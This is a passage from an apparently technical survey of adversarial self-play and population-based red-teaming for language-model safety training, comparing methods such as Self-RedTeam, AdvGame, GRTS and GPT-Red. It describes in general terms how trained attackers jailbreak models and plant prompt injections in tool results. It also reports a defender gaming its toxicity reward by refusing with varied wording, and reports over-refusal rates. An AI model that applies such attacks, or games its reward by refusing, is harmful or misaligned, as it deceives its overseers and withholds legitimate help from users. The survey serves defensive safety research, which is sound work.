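Attacks spread over several turns remained a serious weakness. X-Teaming, which plans such attacks, succeeded in 66% of cases against the trained Qwen2.5 14B, compared with 76% before training. The success rate of PAIR, which refines a single prompt by trial and error, fell from 21.8% to 10.8%.

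### A fixed defender and fixed attacks

In the Self-RedTeam experiments, each side was held fixed in turn to test the effect of a changing opponent. An attacker trained against a fixed defender kept a high success rate, but 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. By the end of training, only about 60% of its prompts kept the intent of their seed request. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. A changing defender therefore seems to stop the attacker from settling on one tactic. However, this comparison does not measure the safety of the resulting defender.

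The second comparison trained the defender on a fixed set of attacks. Both versions of Qwen2.5 14B below also trained on the conversation examples.

| | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, WildGuardTest | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Attack success, DAN | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Harmless XSTest questions answered | 96.9% | 96.3% |

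Self-play did better on two of these attack sets, made no difference on DAN, a collection of role-playing jailbreaks, and slightly increased over-refusal. On Llama 3.1 8B, the two kinds of training took almost the same time, about three and a half hours. These results support training against an attacker that learns, but neither version trained against a mixture of stored attackers.

### When shared weights pull in opposite directions

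La Malfa and colleagues, who showed that always refusing can be an equilibrium, also object to using one set of weights for both roles. Let $g_D$ be the change in the weights that most improves the defender's answers to the current attacks, and $g_A$ the change that most improves the attacks on the current defender. A shared model receives the sum:

$$g_D+g_A=\mathbb{E}\Big[r(a,d)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(d\mid a)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a)\big)\Big]$$

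Here *a* is the attack prompt, *d* the answer and *r* the defender's score. After a safe answer with a positive score, the first term makes the answer more likely and the second makes the prompt less likely. After a successful attack, both signs reverse. (Each gradient has to treat the other role's text as fixed. Otherwise the two would cancel exactly, because one role's objective is the negative of the other's.)

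A small step of size η along $g_D$ changes the attacking role's performance by about $\eta\,g_A\cdot g_D$. If this product is negative, improving the defender weakens the attacker, so the defender then trains against weaker attacks. For example, a hypothetical model with two weights might have $g_D=(3,1)$ and $g_A=(-2,1)$. With separate copies of the weights, the defender would improve at a rate of 3² + 1² = 10 and the attacker at a rate of (−2)² + 1² = 5. With shared weights, the update follows the sum of the two gradients, (1, 2). The defender then improves at a rate of 3 + 2 = 5, while the attacker improves at a rate of −2 + 2 = 0 even though its own gradient is not zero.

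La Malfa and colleagues conclude that shared training settles into a "stagnant middle ground". The formula shows how this could happen but not how often it does. Two separate models would also learn to avoid failed attacks and repeat successful ones, so the signs in the formula are not themselves a problem. The conflict depends on how much the two gradients overlap. A large network might keep them from overlapping because its instructions always specify its role.

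Paulus and colleagues warn that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is unsafe to deploy as a defender.

### Separate adapters on a frozen model

La Malfa and colleagues propose an alternative, *Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play*, which freezes the original model and trains a small add-on for each role. The add-ons use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two narrow matrices to some of the model's weight matrices and trains only the narrow ones. For Qwen2.5 14B, the largest version adds about 2% to the parameter count. The table compares the method with Self-RedTeam, which updates every weight.

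| Qwen2.5 model | Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, HarmBench | Harmless XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None | 94.9% | 24.1% | 96.0% |
| 3B | Shared weights | 88.5% | 15.6% | 93.2% |
| 3B | Separate adapters | 72.1% | 8.8% | 95.2% |
| 7B | None | 89.7% | 23.4% | 91.2% |
| 7B | Shared weights | 72.6% | 15.6% | 88.8% |
| 7B | Separate adapters | 75.6% | 15.6% | 88.4% |
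| 14B | None | 84.5% | 11.9% | 98.4% |
| 14B | Shared weights | 66.1% | 5.6% | 96.8% |
| 14B | Separate adapters | 70.6% | 9.3% | 96.8% |

Separate adapters were clearly better only for the smallest model, and on these two attack benchmarks they were worse for the largest. This fits the idea that larger models have enough capacity for both roles. But the comparison also changes the number of trainable parameters, so it does not isolate the effect of sharing them. The over-refusal figures for separate adapters are uncertain because a second table in the same paper lists 91.5% instead of 88.4% for the 7B model and 98.0% instead of 96.8% for the 14B model.

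The evidence about attackers is stronger. La Malfa and colleagues tested each method's attackers on 100 harmful requests, first against the untrained model and then against the other method's defender (cross-play).

| Attacker | Untrained model, 3B | Untrained model, 7B | Other method's defender, 3B | Other method's defender, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | 18% | 9% | 6% | 6% |
| Separate adapters | 35% | 24% | 17% | 18% |

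They take the cross-play result as a sign that the shared-weight defender is much more permissive. But cross-play changes the attacker and the defender together, and the attackers with separate adapters were already two to three times as successful against the same untrained model, so much of the gap may come from better attackers. Training with separate adapters also sometimes collapsed into nonsense, such as endless exclamation marks.

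*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen et al., 2026) extended the method to *mosaic attacks*, which split a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. Each role again had its own adapter, so the roles influenced each other through the conversations they produced, but neither role's gradient directly changed the other's weights. On attack goals held out from training, the untrained Gemma 4 26B attacker succeeded 63.0% of the time against the untrained defender. A trained attacker raised this to 74.3%, and a trained defender lowered it to 48.5%. For Qwen3.6 35B, the rate was 17.0% before training, 29.0% with the trained attacker and 7.7% with the trained defender.

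Over-refusal increased in most of these tests. On WildJailbreak, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.1% to 10.6% for Gemma and from 1.4% to 6.7% for Qwen. The defenders' figures come from games against the untrained attacker, so they don't measure how well the defence holds against a trained one. They also compare training with no training, so they don't isolate the gain from keeping the gradients apart.

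### Training two separate models

When the attacker and defender are separate models, the attacker needs a good starting point. Models with safety training often refuse to write attacks, and removing that training is not enough to make them good attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested several uncensored models as attackers against GPT-4.1. In single-turn attacks, the best one succeeded on 22.5% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, compared with 79.1% for an attacker the team had trained for the task.

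Wen and colleagues start MAGIC's attacker with supervised fine-tuning on 8,800 disguised harmful prompts that cover 20 rewriting strategies. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the reasoning that leads to each prompt. MAGIC then trains the attacker and defender in turns, freezing one while the other learns. In AdvGRPO, Bullwinkel and colleagues first train the attacker by reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. They found that the defender dominates if both sides start untrained, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones.

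MAGIC and AdvGRPO both use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which samples several texts for the same task and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Paulus and colleagues had found GRPO unstable for joint training. AdvGRPO scores each text on several criteria and normalises the scores for each criterion within the group before adding them up. Otherwise, a criterion whose scores vary from 0 to 1 would outweigh one whose scores vary from 0.8 to 0.9.

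Bullwinkel and colleagues removed the main components of AdvGRPO one at a time, training each version with three random seeds. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak averaged 21.8% for the full method, 30.4% without separate normalisation and 32.1% without attacker pre-training. The standard deviation between seeds rose from 5.4 points to 14.9 and 16.9 respectively. Switching between attacker and defender at every step instead of every ten barely changed the average (22.9%). Separate normalisation and attacker pre-training therefore affected how safe and consistent the defenders were. But all versions trained stably and stayed helpful, so the experiment does not show which difference from AdvGame prevented the instability.

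AdvGame, the method of Paulus and colleagues, avoids numerical scores. Its attacker writes two versions of each seed request, the defender writes two answers to each version, and a judge picks the better of each pair. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the defender minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

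where σ is the logistic function. Training thus raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. The attacker learns from its own pairs in the same way.

AdvGame also generates its training texts with a moving average of each model's past weights. With a decay rate of 0.95, weights from 20 updates ago would normally count about a third as much as the newest ones (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Taken literally, the paper's formula favors the newest weights even more. The average therefore mostly reflects recent weights, and it is a single network, which may not behave like a random choice among the model's earlier versions.

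Removing these features one at a time from the Qwen2.5 7B version gave the following attack success rates.

| AdvGame version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker does not learn to jailbreak | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores one answer at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaging of past weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

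Limiting the attacker hurt performance less than changing the judge or removing the averaging did. Much of AdvGame's advantage over earlier methods may therefore come from more reliable training rather than a better choice of opponent.

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains the judge as a third player, because a fixed judge can become a weakness as training goes on. The judge sorts answers into unsafe, simple refusal, and safe with useful guidance, which earn the defender −1, 0 and 1. It learns from the majority votes of several expert models on conversations from the game. Its accuracy rose from 97.0% to 98.2% for Qwen3 14B and from 48.2% to 56.2% for Qwen3 4B, the smallest judge, which was still wrong almost half the time.

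The attack success rate against the 14B defender fell from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench 2024 and from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench. Tan and colleagues found little change in reasoning ability, but they did not test for over-refusal. That omission is particularly important because the attacker's seeds were harmful requests from HarmBench.

### Safety gains and over-refusal

All of these methods have results for Qwen2.5 7B except *TriPlay-RL*, the mosaic experiments, and Zheng and colleagues' method. The table shows percentages before and after training.

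| Method | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | Harmless XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 86.4 → 48.9 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 94.8 → 96.0 |
| Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play | 89.7 → 75.6 | 99.2 → 98.8 | 91.2 → 88.4 |
| AdvGame | 69.6 → 8.5 | 100 → 94.4 | 82.4 → 81.2 |
| MAGIC | 70.1 → 19.8 | 99.2 → 96.8 | 94.0 → 94.5 |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 85.9 → 31.7 | 99.2 → 95.6 | 95.6 → 95.6 |
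| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 85.9 → 21.2 | 99.2 → 88.8 | 95.6 → 93.6 |

The rows are not directly comparable. Attacks on the same untrained model succeed between 69.6% and 89.7% of the time, partly because the researchers used different judges. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their defender answers more XSTest questions than AdvGame's, but they copied AdvGame's figure from a paper in which the untrained model also answered far fewer. Each method barely changed the XSTest result relative to its own baseline.

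Separate models did better than Self-RedTeam in tests that scored both with the same judge. Paulus and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 41.1% for Self-RedTeam on WildJailbreak, compared with 8.5% for AdvGame. Wen and colleagues measured 44.2% for Self-RedTeam and 19.8% for MAGIC. PAIR succeeded against AdvGame 7.2% of the time, down from 45.0% before training. AdvGame, which trains only on readable prompts, had no advantage against GCG, a search method that can produce unreadable text. GCG succeeded 25.3% of the time against AdvGame and 23.4% against Self-RedTeam.

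Training mostly preserved the defenders' general usefulness. AdvGame's Qwen model kept its score of 71.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its score on Arena-Hard, which compares chat answers, rose from 55.5 to 61.3. MAGIC's 7B defender did about as well on AlpacaEval 2 as it had before training, but the 14B defender's win rate fell from 38.1% to 31.0%. The 14B defender also answered fewer of the harmless questions in XSTest, 88.8% compared with 93.6% before training.

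### Whether the attacker has to keep learning

If joint training works because the attacker adapts, freezing the attacker should make the defender less safe. AdvGame's results are consistent with this, though the effect on HarmBench was tiny. MAGIC's results on Qwen2.5 7B are less straightforward.

| Defender's training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | Harmless XSTest questions answered |
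|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Learning attacker, no initial fine-tuning | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

Attacks succeeded more often against the full method than against the other three versions, but each of those refused many more harmless requests on at least one benchmark. The defender trained without an attacker refused half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, presumably because it had learned to treat disguise itself as a warning sign. Wen and colleagues reasonably call the full method better balanced, but they did not compare the versions at the same over-refusal rate.

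The clearest benefit of a learning opponent is more varied attacks. In *TriPlay-RL*, an attacker trained outside the three-player loop and without a penalty for repetition had a diversity score of 0.004 out of 1. Training it in the loop raised the score to 0.514, and adding the penalty raised it to 0.588. The attacker trained with neither succeeded 98.2% of the time against a weak model but less than 3% against Llama 3.1 8B.

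### Only recent opponents

These methods train against current or recent opponents and don't compute an equilibrium over a stored population. TriPlay-RL trains its defender on prompts from the newest attacker, and MAGIC and AdvGRPO alternate between the current versions of both sides. In Self-RedTeam and Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, the current attacker faces the current defender. AdvGame's moving average includes slightly older versions, but their weight fades within a few dozen updates. None of the methods uses a payoff table, and nothing would make the defender train again on an attack that the attacker had abandoned.

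Zheng et al. and Tan et al. keep old attacks, but use them to reward the attacker for novelty. This broadens the search, but it could also make the defender forget how to stop old attacks, because the attacker loses reward for returning to one even when it has started to work again. In the invented matrix, if the attacker moved on from A1 to seek novelty, the defender would have no reason to keep D1's strength against A1.

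Frequent updates may make cycling less severe. In Balcan and colleagues' linear classifiers, latest-attack training did worst when the defender took many steps against a fixed attack, and most of the methods here change opponents much more often. Wen and colleagues tested MAGIC's attackers and defenders from different stages against each other and found that the attacker improved early on, then struggled to find better attacks. They interpret this as the game reaching an equilibrium. An attacker can also stop improving because its search has narrowed, as Bullwinkel and colleagues observed in AdvGRPO. They tried two methods for keeping the attacker's wording varied, but neither fixed the problem because the attacker kept the same underlying strategy.

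## Red-teaming with populations of attackers and defenders

When a single attacker trains against a single defender, their earlier versions drop out of training. Some projects instead keep more than one attacker or defender, or store attacks that worked before. These projects range from experiments with small research models to the training of OpenAI's products.

### PSRO with language models

The Gamified Red-teaming Solver (GRTS), whose first version dates from 2023, applies PSRO directly to language models. It keeps one population of attackers and one of defenders, each starting with a single three-billion-parameter model. Its developers first fine-tuned the attacker on hostile conversations. They also trained a third model on human safety preferences to score toxicity, and counted any score above zero as harmful.

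Each conversation has three turns. The first prompt comes from a dataset, and the attacker writes the other two. The attacker's reward is the toxicity score plus a bonus for wording that overlaps little with other attacks. The defender's reward is the negative of the attacker's.

Each round follows the PSRO loop, and training each new attacker or defender takes about 20,000 conversations. Every new attacker starts from the original fine-tuned model, so a later attacker is stronger because it had better opponents, not because it trained for longer.

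Exploitability, measured in toxicity points, fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 rounds. These figures were estimated using trained models as best responses, so the true values could be higher. The dataset prompts' attack success rate fell from 52% to 1%, but attacks in the later turns still succeeded about 10% of the time at the end. The last attacker raised the success rate against the original defender from 40% to 70%.

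The developers also compared models from the population with models trained against one fixed opponent.

| Attacker | Defender | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Trained against the fixed attacker | −9.65 |
| From the population | Trained against the fixed attacker | +7.43 |
| Trained against the fixed defender | Fixed | +10.02 |
| Trained against the fixed defender | From the population | −6.90 |

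Each model trained against a fixed opponent beat that opponent easily but lost clearly to a model from the population. A developer who tested only against the training opponent would have seen just the first and third rows.

### Equilibrium weights or just more opponents

The GRTS results do not show whether equilibrium weights helped, because the comparison above replaces one fixed opponent with a growing set of trained ones, which changes the opponents' number, strength and weights all at once. To test the weights alone, one could train two defenders against the same stored attackers, using equilibrium weights on the attackers for one defender and equal weights for the other, and then train a new attacker against each defender. The GRTS paper reports no such test.

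Their description also mixes the two kinds of weights. They present the final mixtures as an approximate Nash equilibrium, but their pseudocode for measuring exploitability gives every stored model equal weight. Their convergence proof is for a noisy form of fictitious play, which moves each side's mixture a small step towards its newest best response:

$$\pi^{t+1}=(1-\alpha_t)\,\pi^{t}+\alpha_t\,\big(b^{t}+\text{noise}\big)$$

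Here $\pi^t$ is one side's mixture after round $t$, $b^t$ is its approximate best response to the other side's mixture, and $\alpha_t$ is the step size. With $\alpha_t = 1/(t+1)$, the mixture is the plain average of all the best responses so far. The proof therefore applies to averaging over old opponents, but not to a solver that can shift all the weight in a single round.

Tests on models outside the training game suggest that the number of rounds mattered more than having a population. The table shows third-turn attack success rates against three of the eight open-weight models that the developers attacked.

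| Target | Attacker before reinforcement learning | Trained against one fixed defender | Population, round 5 | Population, round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 7B | 28% | 19% | 34% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 16% | 10% | 9% | 28% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

The round 12 attacker had the highest rate on all eight models. The round 5 attacker had already trained against several defenders, but on four of the models it did slightly worse than the attacker trained against a single fixed defender, and on a fifth it did no better.

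GRTS's developers also looked for the cycles that the spinning-top hypothesis predicts. The variance of the payoffs rose and then fell during training, which they take as a sign of the spinning-top shape. This is weak evidence of cycling, because payoffs can spread out even when every new attacker beats all the old defenders. Their results mostly show steady progress, with attacks succeeding more often for later attackers and less often against later defenders.

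The attackers chose different topics. Hate speech made up 4% of one attacker's prompts and 47% of another's. Despite this behavioural diversity, the attackers may still succeed against the same defenders.

The toxicity model strongly influenced the game. When the developers trained it on 30,000 examples instead of 300,000, the result was overfitting, less stable training and a more severe loss of variety. The defender also learned to earn high rewards by starting its answers with a stock phrase and refusing. When the developers filtered out answers containing typical refusal phrases, it learned to refuse with different wording. A population of attackers doesn't correct this, since a refusal scores well against all of them.

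### GPT-Red's training loop

Wallace and colleagues list GRTS among the work most similar to GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained on a far larger scale. They started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. The training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a task, such as a coding job or a web search, and a defender from the pool.
2. Choose where the attack will go, typically in the result of one tool call, and give the attacker a goal, such as leaking simulated private data.
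3. Let the attacker try out attacks on the defender and submit a final one.
4. Check that the attack is valid. The attacker earns nothing if it breaks the rules, for example by changing something that a real outsider could not reach.
5. Insert the attack and let the defender carry on with its task.
6. Reward and update both models.

In the third step, the attacker receives the defender's response to each draft, and often the defender's token probabilities. It can then revise the draft or write a program that tests many variants. In a separate test with a frozen attacker, revising attacks succeeded more often than the same number of independent attempts, especially when the attacker could make many queries. GPT-Red is therefore an oracle that searches at two levels, first during training, which improves its general skill, and then for an attack on the particular defender it faces.

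The defender pool includes OpenAI's most robust earlier models, up to GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues do not describe a payoff table or equilibrium solver, or say how often they draw each defender. GPT-Red thus has a population of defenders but lacks the step in PSRO that solves a restricted game.

### Learning and frozen attackers

In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues tested whether the attacker needs to learn. They trained a small GPT-5-series defender to follow a developer's instructions when a user's message conflicted with them. In one version, the attacker was a prompted, frozen language model. In another, the frozen model could also query the defender and refine its attacks. In the third, the attacker learned through self-play.

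The defender trained by self-play improved fastest on held-out direct prompt injections and ended up the most robust. This is good evidence that training the attacker as well helps, since defenders trained against a frozen attacker did worse, even when that attacker could adapt each attack to the defender. But training the attacker takes extra computation, and none of the three versions trained the defender against a weighted set of old attackers.

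Wallace and colleagues also tried training only the attacker. It became better against the defender it trained on, but did worse against other defenders and was more likely to settle on one kind of attack. Attacks had narrowed similarly in the Self-RedTeam experiments when the defender stayed fixed.

### Several defenders and several weaknesses

In preliminary runs with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks even though the defender kept learning. Adding defenders with different strengths reduced this narrowing, because no single attack worked well on all of them.

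To test this, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then took the attacks that succeeded against each defender and tried them on the other eight. Many didn't transfer. The attacker had learned to probe a defender and adapt its attack to what it found.

A population of attackers is less necessary when a single attacker can query the safeguard before choosing an attack. In the invented matrix, A1, A2 and A3 are separate attacks that each work best on a different safeguard, but such an attacker can include all three in one policy. Wallace and colleagues wanted one attacker with varied methods so that OpenAI would not need many specialised ones. However, the variety then depends on what that attacker learned, whereas a stored population still contains an old attack after the newest attacker has stopped using it.

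### Whether this game cycles

During self-play, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to stop a tactic and rose again when the attacker found another. The invented matrix produces the same pattern without either side improving overall, so we can't tell progress from cycling by these swings alone.

The cross-play test between stages of training is more informative. Later attackers were almost uniformly better against every stage of the defender. An equilibrium would therefore put almost all its weight on the latest attacker, as with the ninth adversary in Go, so GPT-Red would gain little from a solver.

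That conclusion holds only for average success on one kind of task, which is all the test measured. Suppose an early attacker beats a defender on 20 of 100 cases and a later one beats it on 60. The later attacker might still miss five of the original 20, and a defender trained only against that attacker would get no practice on those five. All the attackers also came from the same run, whereas the experiment with nine defenders compared different models and found weaknesses specific to each.

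Together, the two experiments suggest that the game is mostly transitive over the course of one run but has many separate weaknesses across models. In such a game, finding new attacks is probably more useful than adjusting the weights of known ones.

### What GPT-5.6 gained

OpenAI added attacks written by GPT-Red to the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6. GPT-Red learned from a pool of past defenders, but GPT-5.6 learned mainly from one attacker. This makes the setup closer to latest-attack training than to PSRO, although GPT-Red writes many kinds of attacks.

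Wallace and colleagues sorted GPT-Red's indirect attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back the whole field of agentic coding and one dataset from each type of task. The table shows the main results.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Direct attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
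| Held-out indirect attacks, datasets and coding tasks | Resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| New GPT-Red attacks on scenarios from a public competition | Under 4% succeeded |
| Human-written attacks from the same competition | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error |

The held-out results are the best evidence of generalisation, but they are much less impressive than the 95.9%. Some of the remaining failures come from ambiguous cases and labelling errors, which keep any model from reaching 100%. The human-written attacks were a comparatively weak test. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the competition's scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13%.

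In August 2026, OpenAI added more results to the model's *system card*, a document about its safety tests. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against the Terra version and 2.94% against the Luna version. If each indirect attack on Sol had an independent 3.77% chance of success, at least one of 20 would succeed about 54% of the time. The real figure is probably lower because successes tend to concentrate in certain scenarios.

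In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, so the low success rate does not depend on a fixed list of prompts. But GPT-Red had trained against models only up to GPT-5.5, so an attacker trained against the finished GPT-5.6 might find more successful attacks.

### Why the gain is hard to attribute

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in much more than training on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.1 had substantial robustness training, but not against a strong automated red-teamer. OpenAI had used GPT-Red's predecessors to train every production model since GPT-5.2, and had also changed the models' general training over the same period. A more capable model may recognise a planted instruction better even without special training.

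A comparison with the previous model, GPT-5.5, is somewhat fairer. According to OpenAI figures reported by The Hacker News (2026), the new model had six times fewer failures on a direct prompt-injection benchmark than GPT-5.5, which was four months older. GPT-5.5 had already trained on attacks from earlier red-teaming models, so the difference reflects both a stronger attacker and everything else that changed in those months.

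OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, in addition to tests by human experts, according to the system card for the GPT-5.6 preview. When jailbreaks are reported, OpenAI reproduces and mitigates them, then tests for them again. This work mainly affects jailbreaks, on which GPT-Red had trained less than on prompt injections, so it is unlikely to explain much of the improvement in the table. However, it makes the product's overall robustness difficult to attribute to GPT-Red.

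Wallace and colleagues say they also evaluated over-refusal but give no figures. The training discourages blanket refusal because a defender is rewarded only if it finishes the user's task. A controlled test would compare two copies of GPT-5.6 trained identically except for the attacks used. The experiment with frozen attackers makes this comparison for a smaller model, but OpenAI has not published one for the production model.

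### Testing GPT-6 with old and new attackers

In its safety overview for the later model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the model as much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, even over longer interactions. OpenAI credits "new robustness safety training techniques" but does not name them there. It also tested Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods and ran new rounds of testing with its latest internal attackers.

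Retesting old jailbreaks can reveal a cycle. In the invented matrix, switching the defender from D2 to D3 cuts A3's success rate from 0.8 to 0.1. Retesting the stored attack A1 would show that its success rate had risen from 0.4 to 0.8. Such tests detect forgetting, but the model improves only if the developer then trains on the old attack again or rejects the new version. The tests also don't show how much weight each old attack should get in training.

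### Replaying past failures

Storing attack prompts is cheaper than storing whole attackers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, introduce Safety Self-Play, in which one model plays both roles and trains again on cases it previously failed. A judge gives each answer a score *s* from 1 for a safe answer to 5 for full compliance with the harmful request. The rewards always add up to one:

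$$r_{\text{attacker}}=\frac{s-1}{4},\qquad r_{\text{defender}}=\frac{5-s}{4}$$

When the defender's reward is below a threshold, the method stores the attack prompt. When the attacker's reward is too low, it stores the harmful goal that the attacker failed to achieve. It then chooses which stored items to replay by the priority

$$(1-\bar r_i)+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}}$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the latest reward on item *i*, $n_i$ the number of times the method has replayed it, *N* the number of items in the pool and *c* a constant. The first term favours items the model still handles badly, and the second favours items it has rarely replayed. For example, let *N* = 100 and *c* = 0.5. An attack with a defender's reward of 0.25 and eight replays has a priority of 0.75 + 0.36 = 1.11. An attack with a reward of 0.5 and no replays has a priority of 0.5 + 1.07 = 1.57, so the method replays it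 first.

The table shows how removing parts of the method affects the attack success rate, averaged here over the six types of jailbreak in the paper's tests.

| Model | No defence | Self-play without replay | Replay without the priority rule | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.7% | 5.1% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.4% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 81.3% | 9.4% | 8.4% | 6.5% |
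| Mistral 8B | 74.9% | 6.5% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

Self-play accounts for most of the improvement. Replay more than halved the remaining success rate for Qwen and Llama, but reduced it by only about a fifth for Mistral. (For Vicuna, the full method's result on one jailbreak is 10.1% in this comparison and 5.1% in the paper's main results. With the lower figure, its average would be 5.7%.)

Some of this gain could come from extra refusals, because all the training goals are harmful and a refusal earns the defender the full reward. The trained models refused between 24% and 25% of the safe prompts in OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. The four other defences in the comparison refused more, but Wang and colleagues give no figure for the untrained models or the versions without replay. General ability also fell somewhat. For example, Qwen's MMLU score went from 79.5 to 72.6.

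The method also differs from double oracle in removing an attack from the pool once the reward on it reaches the threshold. If later training makes the model vulnerable to that attack again, the attacker has to rediscover it. With strict removal, the cycle in the invented matrix could continue. The defender would learn to stop A2, then A3, then A1, with each attack removed once it was stopped, and would return to D1, against which A2 works again. Double oracle avoids this cycle because it never deletes A2.

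Occasionally retesting the removed items would fix this with little extra work. Even then, a stored prompt is weaker than a stored attacker because its text is fixed. A defender might learn to recognise that text without learning to resist the tactic behind it, whereas an attacker could write a new version of the prompt.

### A proposal for web agents

*Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (Raj and Deb, 2026) proposes evolving populations of jailbreaks and safeguards to protect AI agents that act on the open web. The method comes from military simulations, where earlier studies used it to optimise attack and defence strategies. Raj and Deb have not tested it on language models, so their paper provides no evidence about its effect on safeguards.

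The method plays every attacker against every defender and judges each strategy by its combined results. One population evolves for several generations while the other stays fixed, and then they swap. Combining the results is meant to prevent a strategy from specialising against a single opponent. The simplest form gives all opponents equal weight and uses no equilibrium solver.

Unlike PSRO, the method keeps several goals separate. An attack should succeed and be hard to detect, while a safeguard should block harmful answers and avoid over-refusal. The method discards a strategy only if another is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. A developer could then choose from safeguards ranging from strict ones that refuse more harmless requests to permissive ones that let more attacks through. But a game with several separate goals has no single value, so the usual definition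 of exploitability doesn't apply until someone decides how to weigh the goals.

Raj and Deb also suggest measuring how much each side loses to competition by comparing the range of results it can achieve against a fully cooperative opponent with the range it achieves after both sides have evolved. The cooperative opponent would be an undefended model for an attacker and a user with no hostile intent for a defender. The defender's loss would show how much usefulness it gives up because of attacks, which the attack success rate alone does not show.

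The number of conversations required is a major obstacle. With 50 attackers, 50 defenders and 20 attempts per pair, one generation needs 50,000 conversations. PSRO with the same population sizes would need only 99 new pairs per round, or 1,980 conversations, because its old models stay frozen, so their results remain valid. Raj and Deb expect to need either a model that predicts the results using less compute or a sample of opponents. They also leave open whether the alternation would still work on the web, where many independent attackers and defenders would change on different schedules. Because the method would produce strong jailbreaks as well as safeguards, they recommend restricting access to the evolved attackers and publishing only how well the defenders resist them.

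## Turning an equilibrium mixture into a deployed safeguard

A solver for an attacker-defender game returns probabilities, but a provider usually deploys one system. In the invented matrix, the solution uses D1, D2 and D3 with probability one third each, which holds every attack to an average success rate of 0.433. The provider could train a single model against the equilibrium attacks, pick one of the three safeguards at random for each request or each user, or run all three together. These options give very different results once an attacker can try more than once.

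### One model trained against the equilibrium attacks

D1, D2 and D3 tie at 0.433 against the equilibrium attacker, which uses A1, A2 and A3 equally often. All three are therefore best responses, and so is any mixture. But only the equal mixture is an equilibrium defence, because each safeguard alone concedes 0.8 to one of the attacks.

Every equilibrium defence is a best response to the equilibrium attacker, but a best response to that attacker need not be an equilibrium defence, because it only has to do well against that one fixed attacker. Training against the equilibrium attacker doesn't favour any of the three safeguards, so which one it produces may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed.

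Small errors in the weights don't help. If the training mixture has 30% A1 and 35% each of A2 and A3, then D1 concedes 0.45, D2 0.435 and D3 0.415. Training should return D3, which is weakest against A1, the attack that the mixture underrepresents.

Meunier and colleagues show that the same holds for image classifiers. Against any fixed attacker, the best single classifier does as well as the best mixture, so mixing helps only against an attacker that can respond. In their two-classifier example, each classifier alone has the same error rate as the mixture against the equilibrium attacker.

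Training against the equilibrium attacks works if there is only one best response to them, because that response must then be the equilibrium defence. This holds for the linear classifiers of Balcan and colleagues, where the penalty on large weights rules out ties between best responses. A provider who can't rule out ties should add the finished model to the matrix as a new row and run the attacker's oracle against it.

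### A new draw for each request

Suppose the provider draws D1, D2 or D3 afresh for every request. One try of A1 succeeds with probability 13/30, and at least one of five tries succeeds with probability

$$1-\left(\tfrac{17}{30}\right)^5 \approx 0.942$$

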